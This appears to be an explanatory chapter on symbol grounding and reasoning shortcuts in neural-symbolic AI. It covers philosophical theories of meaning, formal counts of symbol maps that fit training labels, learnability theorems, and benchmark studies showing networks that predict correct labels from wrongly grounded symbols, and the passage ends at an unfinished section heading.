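Suppose Steels is right that "wabado" has a meaning for his robots that no person gave them. Suppose also that they all agree to use the word for red traffic lights and some amber ones, and follow the rule "stop if wabado" without error. A passenger would learn nothing from the explanation "stopped because wabado". If an engineer replaces "wabado" with "red light" to make the display friendlier, the explanation will be false whenever the light is amber. The symbol has a meaning for the robots, but the explanation misleads because people don't share that meaning.

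The opacity argument therefore depends only on the question about agreement. Its second step requires the cited symbols to be correct, and the clerk's symbols are correct without any understanding. The clerk's system is still opaque because the driver cannot verify the stamps by reading the rulebook. The driver lacks evidence of agreement, and proof that the room understands English would not provide it, so the argument does not rely on whether Searle was right about computers. Harnad noted that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general, because a program that does its job does not need intrinsic meaning.

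The reader of an explanation therefore wants the outside help that Taddeo and Floridi prohibit. When people label training images "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", they impose their own meaning on the network's symbol. That disqualifies the network as a solution to the philosophical problem, but it makes the symbol more likely to fit its English name. A network that met the zero commitment condition would develop its own meanings, which would match human words only by chance.

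Understanding may help keep a symbol's use in line with its name when conditions change, but it is not a substitute for that agreement. If the clerk's rulebook relied on crosswalk markings, it would fail when someone crossed elsewhere, whereas a person who knows what a pedestrian is would not depend on the markings. Harnad likewise suggested that grounding might improve performance in robotics and machine vision. But a driver who understands the word perfectly can still mistake a mailbox for a person at dusk, and an explanation based on that mistake is false.

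### A mistake, or a different meaning?

Suppose again that the dashcam network, trained only on "stop" and "go", assigns the symbol "red light" to both red lights and pedestrians. One could say that the symbol means "red light" and the network is wrong about pedestrians. One could also say that the symbol has come to mean "red light or pedestrian", in which case the network makes no mistake.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains how it arises for theories on which a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. Foxes seen in bad light can cause the same thought. If a thought is about whatever causes it, then this one is about dogs or foxes, and someone who sees a fox and thinks "dog" is never mistaken. A causal theory therefore needs a principle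 that separates the causes that determine a thought's meaning from those that merely trigger it.

One proposal counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, toward a symbol's meaning. The label "red light" would then be a mistake when glare on a wet road causes it. But the proposal would not make it a mistake to label pedestrians "red light", because the dashcam network does so in broad daylight.

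Fred Dretske used learning to explain why some responses count as errors. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that the learner's symbol responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. The symbol thereby acquires the function of registering dogs, and any later response to a fox is an error. For a neural network, whether a response counts as an error depends on the type of training. Under symbol supervision, the annotators marked pedestrians without traffic lights as "no red light", so training worked against the response to pedestrians, and any later response of that kind is an error. Under label supervision, every pedestrian who triggered "red light" led to the correct label, "stop". Training rewarded that response, so on Dretske's view the symbol acquired the function of registering both red lights and pedestrians.

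Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point. This objection is weaker for networks whose parameters engineers freeze after training. He also pointed out that a fox appearing just before training ended would have triggered the symbol too, so the learner may have learned "dog or fox" unless one appeals to what the teacher intended. That appeal is circular in a theory meant to explain where meaning comes from, but it is harmless in engineering, where the annotators' intentions are the standard the symbol has to meet.

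Ruth Millikan and others look to evolution instead. If rabbits with neurons that respond to dogs survive more often because they freeze soon enough, the neurons have the function of registering dogs. Critics object that evolution might as well have favored a response to anything that looks like a dog. Millikan answers that the rabbits survive because they avoid dogs, since animals that merely look like dogs do not eat rabbits. Others reply that, by this reasoning, the neurons register predators. A network has no ancestors, but training resembles natural selection in that it keeps changes that improve the results. The results improved because the value of the symbol "red light" rose whenever the car should stop, so by analogy the symbol would mean something like "reason to stop".

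Fodor dismissed appeals to biological function, writing that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help with the disjunction problem". Shapiro (1992) disputed this, tracing the problem to Fodor's own assumption that a representation must be causally related to its object. Fodor's alternative compares how the causal links depend on one another. Foxes trigger the dog symbol only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes never did, so the symbol means dogs. This test sensibly classes a network's response to a cyclist's red jacket as a mistake if the network is meant to detect red lights. A network that stopped responding to red lights would probably stop responding to the jacket, but engineers could train it to ignore jackets without affecting its response to lights. Pedestrians look nothing like traffic lights, and the network may detect them through separate features. Neither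 response would then depend on the other, and Fodor's test would not select either meaning.

The same theories have to explain why a thought is about dogs and not about the pattern that a dog casts on the retina. The network's label "pedestrian" is similarly ambiguous when it is applied to a life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus. The label is wrong if it means pedestrians, but right if it means a certain type of pixel pattern, even though the car then brakes for an advertisement.

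According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these theories has won general agreement, but the reader of an explanation does not have to wait for agreement. The encyclopedia distinguishes the meaning of thoughts from the meaning that people confer by convention, as when they agree that a red octagon tells drivers to stop. The names in a rule layer have conventional meanings. By convention, "red light" means red light, because the programmer chose an English phrase and the reader knows English, so the network is mistaken about pedestrians. The disjunctive reading describes what the symbol has come to track inside the system, which matters to someone who wants to repair it.

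For an image with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the two readings have these consequences:

| | The symbol means "red light" | The symbol means "red light or pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Network's assignment | Wrong | Right |
| Explanation, read with that meaning | False | True |
| Belief of a person who goes by the name | False | False |
| Obvious repair | Retrain the network | Rename the symbol |

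A person who relies on the symbol's name ends up with a false belief under both readings, so the opacity argument does not depend on which is right. A test against images that people have labeled according to the symbol's name would also count the same errors under either reading.

Renaming the symbol takes less work than retraining the network, and it would prevent the passenger's dangerous correction, since nobody would set "red light or pedestrian" to 0 just because there was no red light. But the new explanation, that the car stopped because there was a red light or a pedestrian, would only restate the condition in the traffic rule. It would be true whenever the car was right to stop, and the passenger could never learn from it which of the two was present. An engineer would also have to find out what the symbol responds to before renaming it. If it responds to red lights, most pedestrians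 and some brake lights at dusk, no short name will fit, and any longer description is a hypothesis about the network that further images could refute.

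## Why rules and correct answers do not fix what the symbols stand for

Too few training images or a faulty rule might lead a network to assign "red light" to pedestrians. But since 2023, several groups have proved that a system can fit its data perfectly with the wrong symbols even when it has correct rules, unlimited training images and no labeling errors.

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system predicts accurate labels that comply with its rules but grounds its symbols incorrectly. The name is slightly misleading, because the wrong solution need not be easier than the right one. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian has to tell the two apart as well as a correct network does.

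### The definition

The formal definition compares the true symbol values for an image with the values that the network assigns. In the dashcam system, two yes-or-no symbols allow four situations: a red light only, a pedestrian only, both, or neither. Write g for the true values in a situation and α(g) for the values that the network assigns to images of that situation. Write β(g) for the label that the rules derive from g. A correctly grounded network has α(g) = g in every situation. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if three conditions hold:

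- α(g) differs from g in at least one situation.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) in every situation that occurs in the training data.
- The type of network in use can learn α.

Two of the possible shortcuts for the stop rule look like this:

| True situation | Correct map | Swapped symbols | One symbol for everything | Label in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
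| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |

The definition assumes that an image determines the true symbol values and that these determine the label. Digit addition meets both conditions. Real traffic does not always meet the second, since drivers also stop for fallen trees, which a rule with two symbols does not cover. The map α also simplifies what a network does. A network could recognize pedestrians by day but classify them as red lights at night. Its labels would still be right, but its α would mix two assignments for the same situation.

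### Why more data may not help

Training on task labels favors networks that give the correct labels a high probability. Marconato and colleagues prove that a network reaches the best possible score if and only if the label probabilities from its rule layer equal those of the correct system on practically every input. This condition applies to the label probabilities and does not directly constrain the symbols.

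If two symbol assignments lead to the same label, a wrong network can get a perfect score. For example, a network could match the correct one except that it outputs "red light" instead of "pedestrian" for every image with a pedestrian and no red light. Under the rules, both outputs lead to "stop", so the two networks give each label the same probability on every image, including images that nobody has collected yet. More data of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish them. The grounding is not identifiable, which means that the rules and the data do not determine it uniquely.

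The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the change. It shows only that some wrong solution scores as well as the right one. Experiments are needed to measure how often training ends at a wrong solution.

*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) draws the same boundary using statistical learning theory. It treats the rules and data as constraints on the symbols, and shows that a task is learnable if exactly one solution satisfies the constraints and unlearnable otherwise. In unlearnable tasks, the expected error grows with the disagreement among the solutions. For the stop rule, all solutions agree about an empty road, because the rule gives "go" only when neither reason to stop is present. If 30% of images show a reason to stop, a system that gets every label right can have wrong symbols only on those images, so only its explanations of "stop" can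 be wrong.

### Counting the maps that fit

Marconato and Teso found a simple way to count the solutions. If n symbol assignments lead to the same label, the network can map each true assignment to any of the n without changing the label, which gives n^n possible maps. Multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total.

For the stop rule, three assignments lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 possible maps, of which 26 are wrong. Exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, has two assignments for each label, so it allows 2² × 2² = 16 maps, of which 15 are wrong. Without labels, either task would allow 4⁴ = 256 maps, so the labels exclude most of them.

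The count rises steeply with the number of symbols. Marconato and colleagues also discuss a driving rule that adds a third symbol, "green light", and permits "go" for only one of the eight assignments. The other seven lead to "stop", which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 maps.

These totals assume that the labels contain no errors, that every combination of symbol values occurs in the training data, and that the network can learn any map from the whole input to the symbols. The formula also counts only deterministic maps, which always give the same output for the same situation. Training does not draw a map at random, so the fact that 26 of 27 maps are wrong does not mean that training goes wrong 96% of the time.

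Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog do not require a separate count of mixtures of maps. Marconato and Teso show that every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if only one deterministic map fits, it is the only optimal solution. Marconato and colleagues report a more general version of this result, which requires the rule layer to become less confident when probability is split between assignments with different labels. For example, if the probability is divided equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, the sums 1 and 2 each get a probability of only 0.5.

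Switching to another type of neural-symbolic system does not reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts either. Once the symbols are certain, DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks and abductive learning all derive the same label from them, so they all have the same deterministic shortcuts.

The number of maps that fit the examples changes if a network reads parts of the input separately. Marconato and colleagues imagine a digit-addition system with only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. The same network reads each image on its own. The correct reading fits, but so does reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as its readings of the 4 and the 5 add up to 9. It can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as its readings of the 3 and the 2 add up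 to 5. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 maps that fit both examples, 59 of them wrong.

Two more examples remove all 59. If two 5s sum to 10, the network has to read 5 as 5, and if a 5 and a 3 sum to 8, it then has to read 3 as 3. The original examples then determine how it reads 4 and 2.

Reading each bit separately also helps with exclusive-or, but it still allows one wrong map. A network that reads one bit at a time can only keep the bits, flip them, or read everything as 0 or everything as 1. Reading every bit as the same value always outputs "match", which is wrong for pairs that differ. Flipping both bits does not change whether they differ, so the output is always correct and no further data can rule this map out.

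| Task and training data | How the network reads the input | Maps that fit | Wrong maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule, all four situations | Whole image | 27 | 26 |
| Exclusive-or, all four pairs of bits | Both bits together | 16 | 15 |
| Exclusive-or, all four pairs of bits | Each bit separately, same network | 2 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | Each digit separately, same network | 60 | 59 |
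| The same, with 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | Each digit separately, same network | 1 | 0 |

### What sets the count

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues traced the number of shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the range of maps the network can learn.

Rules allow fewer maps if they give different labels to different situations. Take two yes-or-no symbols a and b, with values 0 and 1. If the label is 2a + b, each of the four situations has its own label, and only the correct map fits. If the label is "a or b", three of the situations share a label, so 27 maps fit.

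Training on a second rule over the same symbols can also rule out shortcuts. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, but it still has to stop for pedestrians. If a network that swaps the "pedestrian" and "red light" symbols received this rule only after training, it would drive on when it met a pedestrian in an emergency. If the training data had included labeled emergencies, most of the shortcuts would have failed. Assume that the network recognizes emergencies and that they do not change how it reads the road. A red light alone is then the only situation labeled "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, and an empty road is the only one always labeled "go". A pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light are both always labeled "stop", so the network can still read each of them as either one, which leaves 2² = 4 maps. All four get the "pedestrian" symbol right, and the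 three wrong ones err only about whether there is also a red light.

Some additional labels help more than others. With the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, adding a label for whether the first digit is greater reduces the 60 maps to 15. Adding a label for the product instead reduces the 60 to four. Marconato and colleagues write that sum and product together leave only the correct reading. This is wrong, because exchanging 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. All three labels are needed to exclude every wrong reading.

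Coverage matters because each new situation in the training data adds an equation that a map has to satisfy. If red lights and pedestrians never appear together in training, the network may assign anything to that combination, and the number of maps that fit the data rises from 27 to 3 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 36. Nine of these assign "neither" when both are present, so the car would drive on even though the network got every training label right.

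Besides correct labels, the training objective can require a second network to reconstruct the image from the symbols. This excludes maps that merge different situations. If the first network read two different digits as 4, for example, the second could not tell which one to reconstruct. According to Marconato and Teso, each factor n^n in the count then falls to n!, the number of ways to arrange n things. The stop rule keeps 3! = 6 maps and exclusive-or keeps 2! × 2! = 4. The 60 readings of the two sums fall to 36. Swapped symbols remain possible in every case because a swap loses no information.

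People can also mark the symbols directly in some of the training images. Marking them in one of the three "stop" situations reduces the 27 maps to nine, and marking a second reduces them to three.

Exclusive-or has 15 wrong maps if the network reads both bits together, but only one if one network reads each bit separately. The rule, data and objective are identical, but the second network can learn fewer maps because its reading of a bit cannot depend on the other bit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso also consider the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each label has four assignments, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit if the network reads the bits together. If one network reads each bit separately, only the correct map fits. The wrong map that remained with two bits flips every bit, which gives wrong labels here because flipping three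 bits always changes the parity.

### A theorem about the worst case

The strongest negative result comes from *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The paper measures how much the rules and labels reveal about the symbols with a quantity D, the number of assignments each label excludes, averaged over the data. If there are C possible assignments, D is at most C − 1, which it reaches when every label leaves exactly one assignment. In the dashcam system, C is 4, so the maximum is 3. The label "stop" excludes one assignment and "go" excludes three, so D is 2 if the two labels are equally common.

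They then compare two losses. The label loss is the average negative log probability that the system assigns to the correct label. The symbol loss is the same quantity for the true symbol assignment, and it cannot be measured during training without symbol supervision. The theorem assumes that the network can learn any map from whole inputs to symbols. Under this assumption, if D < C − 1, some network has zero label loss and infinite symbol loss.

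The symbol loss can be infinite partly because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. A network that gives the true assignment zero probability on only one image in a thousand therefore has an infinite average loss. Yang and colleagues describe the worst network as wrong about the symbols on all samples, but under the stop rule a network with zero label loss has to classify every empty road correctly. The theorem therefore proves that a low label loss puts no limit on the symbol loss, but it does not show how many symbols are wrong. Yang and colleagues also prove finite limits for restricted networks, such as those that never become very confident in any assignment.

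### Why digit addition can still work

Under some conditions, labels alone are enough to learn the symbols. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies tasks in which each training example contains several inputs, such as two digit images, and one label that depends on all of them. The inputs are drawn independently from the same source, and the same network classifies each one. The paper proves that the labels are enough in this setting if the rule passes a simple test called M-unambiguity, where M is the number of inputs.

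A rule passes the test if, when all the inputs in an example have the same true value, different values give different labels. Addition and multiplication both pass. For example, two 5s sum to 10, and no other pair of equal digits does. Exclusive-or fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

The test is sufficient when images are drawn independently, because two images misread in the same way will eventually appear together. Suppose a network misreads 1% of all images, all of them 5s that it reads as 6s. About one pair in 10,000 will consist of two such images, and the system will output 12 when the correct sum is 10. A network that never outputs a wrong sum therefore cannot misread 5s in this way. The test is also necessary if learning has to succeed for every possible source of images, because one possible source supplies the same image every time, and a learner then sees only equal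 values.

Rules that pass the test still differ in how quickly they expose errors. When the rule is addition, misreading one digit changes the sum, so the same 1% of misread images would give a wrong sum in about 2% of pairs. Multiplication can hide an error when one digit is 0, because 0 × 5 and 0 × 6 are equal. For M inputs, the general guarantee only bounds the symbol error in proportion to the Mth root of the label error. For addition, the symbol error shrinks in proportion to the label error itself, so the network needs far fewer examples.

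The two theorems do not conflict, because they concern different networks. Yang and colleagues allow a network to look at both digit images at once and assign any pair of digits to any pair of images. Nine pairs of digits sum to 8, ten sum to 9, and so on. Marconato and Teso's formula therefore gives more than 10⁷⁸ maps that get every sum right. One of them swaps the left and right digits. Wang and colleagues consider a network that must read a 5 the same way whatever the other image shows. Of these maps, only the correct one meets this condition. Their theorem also does not cover the system with two training examples and 60 readings, because independent draws would eventually include repeated digits.

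The word "or" in a rule can be harmless for the same reason. For example, a system might receive separate photographs of two traffic lights, read each with the same network, and stop if either light is red. Two green lights must give "go" and two red lights "stop", so the network cannot confuse red with green. The dashcam system instead applies "or" to two different kinds of thing in one picture, and 26 wrong maps fit. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody has yet extended the guarantee to wider classes of networks.

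### Checking the rules before training

A designer would prefer to know before training whether a task admits shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values that meet a list of conditions. The unknowns are the values that the network assigns to each kind of image, and the conditions come from the rules and the training labels. The task is free of shortcuts if the intended mapping is the only solution.

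Their first test is to exchange two values. Suppose four kinds of image stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the training data show only that the first and fourth sum to 3, and that the second and third sum to 3. Exchanging 1 and 2 changes neither sum, so the intended mapping is not the only solution. If each value may appear only once, eight mappings fit in total. Under the stop rule, exchanging "red light only" with "pedestrian only" likewise leaves every label unchanged.

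Takemura and colleagues prove that a task can be free of shortcuts only if every such exchange violates some condition. But a task can meet this requirement and still have shortcuts. Their counterexample works like a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2. The second image must show one hour later than the first, and the third one hour later than the second. Exchanging any two hours breaks the sequence, but moving every reading forward by one hour does not. Three mappings therefore fit: (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

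The two examples are ambiguous for different reasons. In the four-image example, no condition connects the two pairs of images, so the readings within one pair can change without affecting the other. In the clock example, the conditions connect all three images but constrain only the differences between their readings. Knowing the true value of one image is enough to settle the clock example, but the four-image example requires two. Learning that the first image is a 0 leaves two of the eight mappings, and learning the value of the second image leaves one.

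Takemura and colleagues did not find a simple structural property that guarantees a unique solution, and they describe the question as open. Instead, their program searches exhaustively for any mapping, other than the intended one, that meets the conditions. If it finds none, no shortcut exists among the mappings it searched. They also show that the problem is coNP-complete, so anyone can quickly verify a proposed shortcut, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. With ten digits, there are already 3,628,800 mappings that use each digit once.

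Most of their results cover only one-to-one mappings, which never give two kinds of image the same value. This restriction matters more than they suggest, because training on sums alone does not prevent a network from merging digits. One of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that fits these sums. But a network could also read both 2 and 4 as 3, and read 3 as 2, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Another could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2, which merges 3 with 1. The program can also search without the restriction, and a designer who wants a guarantee should run it without the restriction.

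Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe shortcuts as symmetries of the rules. Exchanging certain symbol assignments leaves the labels unchanged, just as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. They argue that a system with no evidence beyond the labels should divide its probability equally among the assignments that the symmetries exchange. For an image labeled "stop", each of the three possibilities would get one third. Their account covers reversible relabelings, which are only six of the 27 maps for the stop rule, including the correct one. The other 21 merge situations, so nobody could recover the true situation from the symbols.

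### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam similarly argued that the truth of whole sentences cannot determine what their words refer to. Suppose a language has names that refer to objects and predicates that apply to groups of objects. We can shuffle all the objects in the world, so that each has exactly one replacement. We then reinterpret the language so that every name refers to the replacement of its old object, and every predicate applies to the replacements of its old group.

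Suppose "Felix is a cat" is true because Felix belongs to the group of cats. Under the new interpretation, "Felix" refers to Felix's replacement and "cat" refers to the replacements for cats. Felix's replacement is one of these, so the sentence is still true. By the same reasoning, every other sentence stays true or false as before. In Putnam's example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but "a cat is on a mat" is still true in exactly the same circumstances.

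Reasoning shortcuts have the same basic structure. Training checks the label, which depends on several symbols together, much as the truth of a sentence depends on several words. Changes to the symbols can therefore cancel out and leave the label the same. If 4 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 6, the sum is still 9, and if two different bits both flip, they still differ.

But Putnam's argument allows far more freedom than a rule layer does, because it reinterprets every word, including those for relations. Any shuffle of the ten digits is then acceptable, as long as the meaning of "plus" changes to match. In a neural-symbolic system, the addition program still adds ordinary numbers, and the label 9 still means 9. When one network reads each digit separately, these fixed meanings can therefore leave only one mapping from images to digits that fits the correct answers.

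Without labels, even more readings of the images can satisfy the rules. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which the system receives three images and only has to make the first two digits sum to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. If the data include every addition with a one-digit result, only this reading and the correct one fit. Whatever number the network reads for 1, it has to read twice that number for 2 and nine times that number for 9. It can therefore only read 1 as 0 or 1, because nine times any larger number is not a digit. A single example with a known sum other than 0 would exclude the all-zero reading.

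A second difference is that a wrong map in a perception module has observable effects, because it changes which real inputs trigger a symbol. Anyone can show the network an image of a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights and see whether it triggers "red light". Putnam's reinterpretation has no observable effect, since speakers would utter the same sentences in the same circumstances.

Putnam anticipated the reply that causal contact between words and things fixes what the words refer to. He answered that a theory of causal contact would only add more sentences, whose words we could also reinterpret. Critics including David Lewis and Michael Devitt objected that the causal connection itself would fix reference, regardless of any theory about it. An engineer does not have to take sides, because the names in a rule layer already have conventional meanings.

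However, contact with inputs does not by itself fix what the symbols stand for. The dashcam network trains on real images, and all 26 wrong maps still fit. The digit network does better because the same digit recurs in different pairs, and each pair's sum restricts how the network can read that digit. An image with only a pedestrian always has the same label as one with only a red light, so a million more pictures of pedestrians labeled "stop" would not rule out any of the 27 maps.

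## How often trained systems assign the wrong symbols

Counting the maps that fit the labels does not show which of them training will reach, so researchers train a system, usually on task labels alone, and compare its symbols with human annotations of test images. High label scores with low symbol scores indicate a reasoning shortcut, since a system that had learned badly would score low on both.

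### Leaked labels in a Sudoku solver

In 2019, a system called SATNet seemed to have learned symbols without labels. SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers gave it Sudoku puzzles, each made of 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each empty cell. One network read the images, and SATNet filled in the grid. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the system solved 63.2% of 1,000 new ones, and the paper received an honorable mention at a leading machine learning conference. The developers calculated a maximum of 74.8%, because a network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly will read all of the roughly 36 clues correctly in only about three out of four puzzles.

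Chang, Flokas and colleagues found that SATNet's training code leaked the symbols (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, 2023, first released in 2020). The training penalty compared all 81 cells with the solution, including the cells that already held clues. The correct value of a clue cell is the digit in its image, so the penalty taught the network to read digits directly. The same code does no harm with typed puzzles, because the system already has the clues.

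The team first ran the original code ten times from different random starting points. Eight runs failed completely, and the average test accuracy was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the network had learned to read digits from the leaked labels. The team then removed the clue cells from the penalty. Accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test puzzles, and the network never read digits better than chance. On typed puzzles, accuracy stayed at 97.6%.

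The answers were wrong too, so this was not a reasoning shortcut. The case shows how easily symbol supervision can be mistaken for learning from labels. It does not show that the task is impossible, because the solutions still contain the information needed to identify the clues. In a row with a single clue, for instance, the clue is the digit missing from the other eight cells. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later reached full accuracy without the leak by adding a pre-training stage that needs no digit labels.

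Chang and colleagues also proposed an easier test, in which the network reads one digit and SATNet passes it to the matching output. When both parts learned at the fastest rate the team tried, nine runs in ten failed, but careful tuning brought accuracy to 99.1%. That score measures only the final output, so it can miss errors in the symbols the network passes to SATNet. If the network calls every 3 a 7 and every 7 a 3, SATNet can learn to swap them back.

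### Right sums from wrong digits

SATNet had to learn its rules, but in 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested three systems that used rules written by people: DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks and a network trained with semantic loss. They first used training data that covered every combination of symbols. For each system, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly and counted how many assigned the wrong symbols.

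On the parity of three bits, every run had wrong symbols, even though the networks received the true bits as input rather than images. On digit addition, wrong symbols appeared in 97% of runs with DeepProbLog, 100% with logic tensor networks and 83% with semantic loss. When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, no run had wrong symbols, which is consistent with the counts of possible maps.

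In the next experiment, digits were still read separately, but the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd ones. This allows errors that cancel out, such as reading 4 as 3 and 8 as 9. The team also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, the full driving dataset behind the dashcam example, which has real images, 21 symbols and four possible actions.

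The results below are F1 scores for labels and symbols, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a system's assignments that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.

| Task | System | Supervision | Label F1 | Symbol F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | DeepProbLog | Labels | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits | Semantic loss | Labels | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd digits | Logic tensor networks | Labels | 98.1 | 0.3 |
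| Real driving images | DeepProbLog | Labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving images | DeepProbLog | Labels and symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Real driving images | DeepProbLog | Symbols only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Random guessing among ten digits would give a symbol score of about 10, so scores below 1 mean that the networks consistently mislabeled the digits. Two of the three systems still got nearly every sum right.

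The driving results are less clear-cut. Even when the network learned from people's marks, its symbols scored only about 60, so learning from labels alone accounts for roughly 21 of the 61 missing points. Hard images and faulty marks probably explain much of the rest. In many scenes, annotators had marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent when they were present. DeepProbLog's predicted labels were also far from perfect, so it had not found a solution of the kind the theorems describe. Still, the version with the worst symbols predicted the actions best. For some actions, it assigned every training scene the same combination of symbols, so its explanations for those actions would have given the same reasons whatever was on the road.

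### Five systems on one set of tests

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) collected tasks that admit shortcuts into a test suite, rsbench. They ran five systems ten times each on three of the tasks. The first task uses the even and odd digits again. In the second, a system receives several images of colored shapes and decides whether they all follow the same pattern, such as "all shapes have the same color". The third uses a computer-generated version of the driving dataset.

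DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks learned from labels alone. The third system was a concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone, using a learned final step instead of a rule layer. It needs some symbol supervision, so the team marked a few of its symbols in 100 digit examples, 20 shape examples and about 700 driving scenes. The last two systems were a plain network and one built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Neither has named symbols, so the team searched their internal activity for patterns that correspond to each symbol.

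Each cell in the three task columns gives the label F1 followed by the symbol F1. The last column gives the label F1 on the driving task after the rules change.

| System | Digits | Shapes | Driving | Driving, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic tensor networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
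| Plain network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

No system had a symbol score above 61 on any task. On the digit task, DeepProbLog got most sums right while using only about half of the ten digits. The symbol scores in the last two rows are less reliable because the search for patterns adds noise. Label scores depend on the details of training. Logic tensor networks scored 98 on the digit labels in 2023 and 66 here, but their symbol score was close to zero both times.

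The concept bottleneck model had the best symbols on every task, as expected of a system trained on annotated symbols. On shapes and driving it also had the worst labels, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a last step too simple for those tasks. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tuned their systems by label score, which they say is common in the field. A developer who chose among the systems here by label score would reject the bottleneck model on both tasks and, on the real driving images, the version of DeepProbLog with the better symbols.

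These figures don't measure how often deployed systems assign the wrong symbols. Bortolotti's team chose its tasks because they allow shortcuts, and most of the images show single digits, simple shapes or rendered streets. In their 2026 review, Marconato and colleagues list many benchmarks on which systems trained in the standard way learned the wrong symbols, but they say the frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. This is partly because measuring symbol accuracy requires images on which people have marked the symbols, and developers train on labels alone mainly to avoid that expense.

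### The ambulance that may pass red lights

Wrong symbols may not harm decisions until someone uses them under different rules. In 2023, the ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must stop for pedestrians was only a hypothetical example. Bortolotti and colleagues tested it by keeping the symbols from the driving task and adding the emergency exception to the rules.

All five systems did worse. DeepProbLog fell by 18 points, logic tensor networks by 10, the bottleneck model by 15, the plain network by 46 and the network built on CLIP by 9.

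The results for DeepProbLog are the easiest to interpret because its rule layer applies the new rules exactly. Correct symbols would have produced correct labels, so all its errors, before and after the change, come from the perception module. The 18-point drop comes from symbol errors that did not affect the decision under the old rules. Some of these may be ordinary misreadings, which the score does not separate from systematic confusions.

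The cause is harder to establish for the other kinds of system. A plain network has no rule layer where an engineer could write the exception, so it would have trouble with new rules whatever it had learned about pedestrians. The network built on CLIP also has no rule layer, yet its performance fell least, even though its symbols scored lowest. So a symbol score is a poor guide to how well a system of a different design will handle new rules. The label score is also an average over four actions, so we can't tell from it how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian.

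Average scores can hide differences between symbols that matter just as much. According to the 2026 review, Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) showed that the rules can make some symbols much harder to learn than others, even when all are equally common. Suppose a system sees two digits and its label is the larger one. If all digits are equally common, 19 pairs in 100 have the label 9 and only one has the label 0, so the network gets far more feedback on 9. If the developer balances the labels instead, 0 becomes the easiest digit, because the label 0 means both digits are 0. Likewise, a driving system with a good average score could be poor at recognizing pedestrians.

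### Symbols from pretrained models

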